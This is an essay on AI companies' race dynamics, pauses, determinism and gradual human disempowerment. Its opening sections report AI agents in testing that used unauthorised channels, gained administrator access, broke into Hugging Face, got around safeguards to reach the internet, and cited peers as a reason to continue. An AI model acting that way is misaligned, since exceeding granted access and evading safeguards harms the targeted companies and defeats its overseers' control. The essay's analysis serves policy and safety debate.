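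Working in a group may have made OpenAI's agents behave worse. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. People also behave differently in groups. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. A similar effect may have influenced the agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, though METR could not test this.

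In one small episode, though, one of OpenAI's agents restrained another while both were using stolen access. The first agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the group to approve or veto the idea. The second vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent obeyed.

OpenAI's agents might have behaved badly even alone. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found other agents, and Mythos 5 attacked the software project without being part of a group of hundreds. Working as a group made a far larger attack possible for OpenAI's agents, and probably made it easier for each one to join in.

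### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can rule on that claim without deciding whether the agents had intentions.

According to METR, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June one gained administrator access to the shared service, and on 4 July the agents' heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, addressed the weakness that had given the agent access, and wiped the service. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

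OpenAI could reply that breaking into another company is very different from leaving messages on a shared service, and that nobody had programmed the agents to do it. That would bring the case closer to Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap than the Tempe crash was. But negligence usually requires a company to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact course of events. OpenAI had also told these agents to practise hacking, with the usual filters against it switched off. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Testers need to switch them off to measure what a model can do, but that makes isolating the agents much more important.

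OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". It has deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and its own researchers can no longer use it. The negligence claim, however, depends more on the warnings OpenAI had received by 7 July and what it did about them before it restarted the tests.

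## AI companies founded for safety and the race between them

OpenAI, which California is suing over the attack on Hugging Face, began as an attempt to put AI into better hands. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued Altman.

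That December they launched OpenAI as a non-profit. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wanted a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They promised to share any patents with the world, and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their donors' $1 billion in the next few years. They also hoped that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) published that day in *OpenAI Announced*. The word "safely" no longer appears on OpenAI's own page.

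Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left to found Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. When it announced its first $124 million in funding, Anthropic (2021) described itself as an AI safety and research company and expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". The announcement doesn't mention rivals. Amodei (2026) later explained the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a company that built AI carefully could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

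Both companies were founded on the idea that the danger of AI depends heavily on who builds it, so they are an unusually direct test of what good intentions can do.

### How each company joined the race

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A year later, OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it set up a company whose investors could earn a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red".

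OpenAI's non-profit board still had legal control of the company, and in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within the week. The board never clearly gave safety as its reason, so this was not a simple contest between safety and money. But legal control gave the board little practical power once the staff could take their work to another company.

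Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but did not release it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By its third funding round, in 2023, Anthropic was promising to improve its chat products.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, though Altman said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

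Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks the influence it brings justifies this. He calls the way this influence works a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company, though there is some outside support for his account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. However, governments were asking for such frameworks at the time, so Anthropic's example can't have been the only reason.

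### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained why careful people might cut corners. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

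In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's, which would be worth almost s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as

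s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

So the highest safety level the leader can sustain is Δ / e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, its safety level can be at most 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it could take every precaution.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues also concluded, less obviously, that information about capabilities makes it more dangerous. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ / (n × e), where e is enmity, or 1 if that is lower. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chances of disaster are as follows.

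| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race may be far ahead or too far behind to win, and cutting safety would then gain it nothing. If it learns that the race is close, it has more reason to cut safety, because even a small cut could decide who wins.

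Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the runner-up's enmity. A leader that cared solely about humanity would therefore have no more room for safety than a selfish one. It would still run the risk, because if it dropped out, a team taking even fewer precautions would win. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, defends Anthropic similarly. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 per cent when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. His numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends entirely on the gap between them. Anyone who trusts their own company more than its rivals can make the same argument, and OpenAI's founders had made it about Google.

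The model simplifies the race by assuming a single prize, no agreements between teams, and no regulator. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If customers and recruits reward careful companies, as Amodei believes, some precautions would raise a team's score, and competition would encourage teams to take them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies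 are rarely more than a few months apart.

This comes close to the first step of the counterfactual test, because one company became more cautious while its rivals' aims stayed roughly the same. Some simple arithmetic sets a limit on what that can achieve. Suppose company A would develop some dangerous capability in 12 months and company B in 14. If A stops for six weeks, it gets there after 13½ months, still ahead of B, and the capability arrives six weeks late. If A stops for six months, B gets there first, in month 14, and the world has gained only two months. As long as B carries on as before,

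delay to the frontier = the leader's pause or its lead over the next company, whichever is shorter

The frontier here means the most capable AI that anyone has. A pause longer than the lead also lets B arrive first, which is a drawback if B is the less careful company.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think this delay postponed dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, in which AI increasingly speeds up the research that produces its successors. It assumes that Anthropic delays only the pretraining run and continues the rest of its research. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the postponement.

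A pause can achieve little partly because rivals catch up, and partly because a company that delays one big training run can go on improving its methods with the models it already has. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes the second point about another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. During the wait, researchers use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

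That wait would still have a larger effect than the training delay if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to each successive model. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on a contested forecast of how much AI will speed up its own development.

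Delaying the next model was only part of the purpose. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, that could matter a great deal even if the model arrived on almost the same date. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic used the time that way. Archimedes, another LessWrong commenter, wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

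### Can a pause change what others do?

The arithmetic treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, but people who favour a voluntary pause expect a pause to change it. A company that gives up part of its lead shows that it means what it says about the risks. That may make it easier for a rival to slow down too, or for a legislator to require a slowdown.

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules.

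Anthropic's announcement probably did not cause this, because OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the perplexity measure the week before. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most powerful models in September, after a model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's pause came before Anthropic's, so if one influenced the other, OpenAI's influenced Anthropic's.

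Altman and Brockman's proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a perplexity limit would do some good but that companies could game it, since a model can be very capable and still score badly at predicting text. In the same post as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI praises competition because it "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

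The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is firmer, but it came two months before Anthropic's announcement, so the delay can't have caused the accord either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by the companies' boards. Basu presents it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures and sums up its terms as "police yourselves". President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

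Persuasion may have played some part. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the essay by that night, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented. Just over two weeks later, the accord recommended similar evaluators for all companies. Anthropic's example may therefore have helped spread a practice that places a fairly small burden on companies. Nobody has yet shown that another company slowed down because Anthropic did, although a week is too short to expect that.

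Many people in these companies want the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Since so many employees asked for this help, a lack of concern is probably not the main obstacle to slowing down.

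### "The future of AI is already written"

Some people in the industry think no one can change the course of AI. Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, builds simulated work tasks for training AI agents, and its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. In 2025 its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, published *The future of AI is already written*, a nearly pure statement of technological determinism. They argue that people cannot choose AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, because replacements will be so much more useful that somebody will build them. The only choice, in their view, is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

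Mechanize's founders first argue that inventions tend to appear once the knowledge they need is ready, whoever is working on them. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1886, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. Mechanize's founders add that societies with no contact with one another have developed many of the same technologies.

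They also expect attempts to stop a technology to fail when it gives whoever adopts it an overwhelming economic or military advantage. They point to nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. Societies have held back some technologies, but in their view mostly ones that offered modest benefits or had good substitutes.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that removing one inventor seldom prevents an invention, but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Another laboratory would probably have found tetraethyl lead if Thomas Midgley hadn't, but chemistry didn't require Americans to burn it for half a century. Lists of simultaneous inventions are also a biased sample, because nobody can list the inventions that people could have made at some date but didn't.

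The argument from failed restraint has a similar weakness. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had already collected counterexamples in her LessWrong post *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and many kinds of medical research. Mechanize's founders can reply that none of these offered an overwhelming advantage. But if they judge a technology's advantage by whether anyone managed to restrain it, no example could count against them. Nuclear weapons are the fairest test, since their advantage was plain from the start, and the result is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. Restraint seems to have greatly limited how many states have nuclear weapons, though it didn't eliminate them.

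In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that if AI replaces workers, governments and companies will have little reason to invest in people. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead. Mechanize's founders would answer that such tools will lose in the market to AI that replaces workers. They may be right in the long run, but the order in which the technologies arrive can still matter. For instance, if tools that help workers come first, workers might keep enough bargaining power in the meantime to influence the rules.

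Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that such ideas are attractive, and therefore spread, because they relieve the pain of working on, or even thinking about, a technology that might replace humanity. They include the idea that the outcome is good, heroic or inevitable. On this view, people who believe the outcome is inevitable don't have to ask whether they should have acted differently, an excuse that is particularly convenient for a company that sells the means of automating jobs.

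That is a reason to check Mechanize's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it, since people can have selfish reasons for believing something true. The stronger objection is that the argument, even if correct, does not excuse Mechanize. The company accepts that people can hasten automation. If dangerous AI is inevitable and people need time to make it safe, then it matters if somebody makes it arrive sooner.

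### Momentum and selection

Historians have mostly rejected hard determinism, but some accept a weaker version. The American historian Thomas Hughes argued that people can shape a technological system fairly easily while it is young, and that it shapes them more as it grows, which he called technological momentum. His early example was the German chemical industry. During the First World War it built huge high-pressure plants to make ammonia and trained engineers to run them. After the war, the company that owned the plants looked for another use for those skills and settled on making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imports, and in 1933 the company made a deal with the new Nazi government, which guaranteed a price for it.

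On Hughes's account, AI was much easier to redirect in 2015, when OpenAI's founders expected to spend only a fraction of $1 billion, than it is now that investors, data centres and thousands of careers depend on its growth. But Hughes thought that a large system with momentum could still change course if enough of the things supporting it changed together.

Allan Dafoe, whose later article with Zwetsloot introduced the structural perspective on AI, argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that competition can determine which technologies prevail even when people choose them freely. Groups that adopt whatever brings wealth and military power tend to grow, while the others tend to shrink, copy them or fall under their control. This mechanism doesn't depend on a system's age. Each group's decision would look free on its own, but over a century the groups that chose otherwise would largely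 disappear.

Competition selected companies that could persuade themselves to compete, whatever reasons they gave. This explains the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic better than Mechanize's tech tree does. Neither company had to build commercial chatbots, but a laboratory that refused to raise money in 2019 would probably not have been at the frontier in 2026, and we would not be discussing its good intentions.

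In Dafoe's argument, the outcome is close to fixed only where competition is strong, so people who weaken the competition regain some freedom to choose. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, take the competition as given.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* aims to change the competition itself. Lifland calls its preferred course "Plan A", an international deal to slow AI down. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. Companies would not build dangerous systems until people knew with high confidence how to make them safe, which he expects to take many years. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would switch to "Plan B", resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while looking for ways to slow China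 down.

The case for a treaty rests on how short the leads between AI developers are. One company acting alone can delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next company, perhaps a few months. Amodei estimates that American models are generally no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a law binding every American company could delay the frontier by up to a year. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, only an agreement that includes China would delay the frontier long enough.

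Amodei agrees with part of this. He wants coordination with China on safety and laws that cover every American developer. But he still thinks pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland objects that Amodei seems to expect a slowdown within America alone to make the risks that small. Häggström (2026) is blunter in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85.

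The Montreal Protocol shows that rivals can agree to give up a profitable technology, but an AI treaty would be harder to reach. The makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell, scientists could measure CFCs in the atmosphere, and no government thought that refrigerants would determine the global balance of power. A country that secretly continued its AI research could gain a great deal, so each side would need a way to check how the other was using its computers. Lifland's group favours caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could probably check such a cap more easily than a company's claim that its model is safe, but they would need access to data centres that each side regards as military assets.

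## Gradual disempowerment, a catastrophe forecast without a culprit

People could lose control of their future even if a treaty between America and China stopped companies from building AI that turns on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could hand over work and decisions bit by bit, usually for good reasons, until they could no longer steer their own economies, cultures and governments. This could happen without anyone plotting a takeover. It fits DeepMind's definition of structural risk because changing one person or one AI system would not prevent it.

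### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states give people what they want, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The institutions also need people's work, which may protect people even more than voting does. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

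Firms pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want. About 60 per cent of America's GDP pays for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few jobs to move to.

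States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep some of them content. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that had automated weapons and was funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to fear from protesters and less to gain from educating children. The nearest precedent is the "rentier state", whose government is funded largely by oil or similar income and can therefore give its citizens less say.

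Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and exchange material could keep such an ideology going with few human believers. A small and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their articles became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make another company's model behave the same way.

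Ordinary decisions are enough to cause gradual disempowerment, such as a manager automating a department to cut costs or an official letting AI process claims to clear a backlog. People might grow richer while they lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In a simple model they present, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so the early figures would look reassuring. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get basic necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

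### A wholesaler that can't go back

A hypothetical food wholesaler buys an AI system to suggest what to order. A human buyer approves each order, and less food spoils. Then a rival lets its own system place orders directly. The rival gets the best prices because it acts within seconds, and it starts taking customers. The wholesaler's managers would like to keep the human check, but they drop it to avoid losing more customers.

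Suppliers switch to AI too, and soon the systems are negotiating thousands of contracts an hour. The wholesaler stops training buyers because the job is disappearing, and its experienced buyers retire. A legislator proposes that a person should approve every large food contract. The industry warns, correctly, that this would raise prices. The government now gets more tax from automated firms than from wages, and it lets the bill lapse.

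Ten years later, the systems have stopped supplying many small towns, where deliveries earn less. The government orders firms to bring back human buyers, but hardly anyone knows how to do the job, and switching the systems off would empty the shops within days. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls a stage like this "irreversible entanglement". It describes companies replacing human managers with AI because refusing would cost them money, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority".

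At the first step of the counterfactual test, a more public-spirited manager at this wholesaler would change little, because rivals would take its customers. At the second step, an industry-wide law requiring human approval might have worked in the early years, while buyers still knew their trade. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such a rule costs, the harder firms will try to get around it, and that countries without the rule may pull ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race describes much the same pressure, but here it affects every industry that can use AI.

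### How pressure spreads between systems

A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence spreads between institutions just as easily. For decades, tobacco companies spent money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could lobby and advertise in the same way, then spend its growing profits on more of both.

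Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the state for money and no longer fund it through their taxes. If the government later stops paying anyone who protests, the protesters have no labour or taxes to withhold. A state that polices AI propaganda gains power over what people may hear. Giving voters more control over the state would help limit that power, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whatever has been shaping voters' opinions.

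Kulveit and colleagues don't say which system has to fail first. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it is culture, because people use the values they get from culture to govern everything else. In its account, a distorted culture produces bad politics, which produces weak regulation, which lets in more AI. Its main evidence, that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, is more contested than the paper suggests. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithm for three months, and their political attitudes hardly changed. But three months is too short to rule out a slower effect on a whole society.

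### Earlier versions of the forecast

Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment centres on what a machine is trying to do, described a similar failure in *What failure looks like* (2019) and called it a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Machine learning works better for goals that people can measure than for goals they can't. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As systems trained on measurable goals take over more decisions, the figures keep improving while the things people cared about get worse. Eventually nobody understands the systems well enough to correct them.

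Andrew Critch emphasized the process more than the machines. In a 2021 post he described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue no matter which people or machines carry them out, because another takes over when one stops. In his main example, companies automate their management and trade mostly with other automated companies, until this "production web" uses up resources that people need to live. Critch and Russell included a version of this story in *TASRA*. In 2024 Critch estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

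The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, which happen suddenly, from "accumulative" ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights weaken society until a shock brings it down. In Kulveit and colleagues' forecast, catastrophe can happen without a final shock, so there may be no moment when everyone realises something has gone wrong.

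### Does the forecast lack a mechanism?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group of technological determinism. He argues that in their scenarios people barely react as AI spreads through society, and all the feedback makes matters worse instead of slowing the process. He wants forecasters to specify social mechanisms, the recurring ways people and institutions affect how a technology spreads.

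Jedlička suggests that people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, and that they organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also suggests that countries with different laws will adopt AI at different speeds. Finally, he thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause enough upheaval to change or stop its development before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

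The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and expect AI surveillance to make it less effective. Jedlička's examples are also less encouraging than they look. The British government sent some 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. The writers won limits on how studios use AI, but at a time when studios still needed writers. If AI removes that need, resistance has to succeed before then. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before people revolt.

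His demand for mechanisms is older than the debate about AI. In the early 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster complained that Marxists explained institutions by pointing out that they served capitalism, without showing who had done what to bring them about. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman argued that a full explanation has to show how social conditions affect individuals, what those individuals then do, and how their actions add up to the outcome. He thought the last step was the hardest. Max Weber had argued that Protestant beliefs changed how people worked and saved, but Coleman thought Weber never showed how those habits combined to produce a capitalist economy.

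Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar standard to AI. They argue that evidence for one link in a chain leading to catastrophe is not evidence for the next. In particular, they say that people who delegate a lot to AI haven't permanently lost power if they can still take it back.

By this standard, the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strong. A manager has a clear reason to adopt AI when rivals have, and ordinary competition makes adoption widespread because firms that refuse lose customers. The fall in wages also follows, provided AI can do nearly all the work.

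The evidence only partly supports the link from lost wages to an unresponsive state. Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes have less reason to bargain with them, but political scientists disagree about whether oil money makes countries less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and still is, and today's rich democracies would also start with working institutions. But the Norwegian government has always needed Norwegian workers and soldiers, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes short-sighted policy as another mechanism.

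The cultural part of the argument is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues explain why harmful ideas might no longer die out, but say less about why people would keep choosing these over beneficial ones.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from most people losing power to everyone losing it. If automated companies make huge profits, they will still have owners, and the reasons workers lose their influence don't explain why the owners would lose theirs too.

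### Attempts to model and measure it

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) drew gradual loss of control as a flowchart based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He classed it as unintentional and caused by many agents, whereas he classed a biological attack as intentional and caused by one. The flowchart makes it easier to see where somebody could intervene, but it does not show how likely each step is.

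*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured disempowerment in actual AI use, though on a much smaller scale than the forecast. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. In some, Claude wrote an entire personal message, which the user apparently sent unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over time, and users gave the riskier conversations higher ratings.

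The ratings fill part of the gap in the cultural link. If people prefer a chatbot that makes up their minds for them, and companies train chatbots to please users, the drift can come from choices that satisfy both. *Who's in Charge?* connects this to the economy by suggesting that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but express their members' values less faithfully, they may still win. However, the study covers one company's chatbot and judges how a conversation might affect a user, so it can't show whether humanity as a whole is losing control.

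To find that out, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

### Would well-aligned AI prevent it?

Many AI safety researchers doubt that any of this could happen if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that truthful AI systems would warn leaders that they were about to lose control. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and nearly all of them want to keep their power, so they should be able to agree to stop. Shareholders could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves.

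The notes accept that wages could disappear and that a small elite could end up with the power. But their guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They add that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that people might be wrong to withhold control from an AI that was better motivated and more competent than they are.

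In online discussions, Kulveit replied that an institution's AI will serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in how it collects or spends the money. The example shows that formal ownership can outlast real control. It is a weaker model of quiet decline, because English kings lost much of their power through violence. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled England in 1688.

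Another reply relies on competition. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, while another gives the same order but insists that people stay in charge. If the first kind of company always wins, eventually only companies that people don't control will be left. Critics answer that keeping people in charge need not put the second company at much of a disadvantage, because a well-aligned AI could compete just as hard and let its owners decide what to do with the profits. That seems right if the owners can quickly confirm that the AI is well aligned. If the checks take months and every new model needs them, the careful company keeps falling behind.

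Leaders might also hear the warning and continue anyway. One defender of the forecast imagines people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves their AI free to do anything. Leaders who refused the deal might lose to those who accepted it. Even if all the leaders wanted to stop, they would have to agree on how much each should give up.

The objection works well against the claim that everyone would lose power, but much less well against the claim that people who live on their wages would, because an AI could warn them without giving them any means to act. Today's owners also cannot be sure that they would keep control. English landowners were very rich when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost much of their power to factory owners.

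### Handing over decisions on purpose

The forecast assumes that people will give up control without meaning to, but some may choose to. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take charge in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

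Supporters of handing decisions over to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, insisting on driving causes needless deaths. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomes one.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." But *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, describes a handover that nobody consciously chooses, and refusing an open handover does not prevent that kind.

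*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said companies might need to slow or stop some automation, for instance when AI helps build its successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject, and that Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September.

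Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single task, but the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues forecast happens almost entirely through single tasks. The wholesaler never asked AI to govern anything. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. If he is right, the companies' public disagreement matters less than the fact that they are all automating the same kinds of work.

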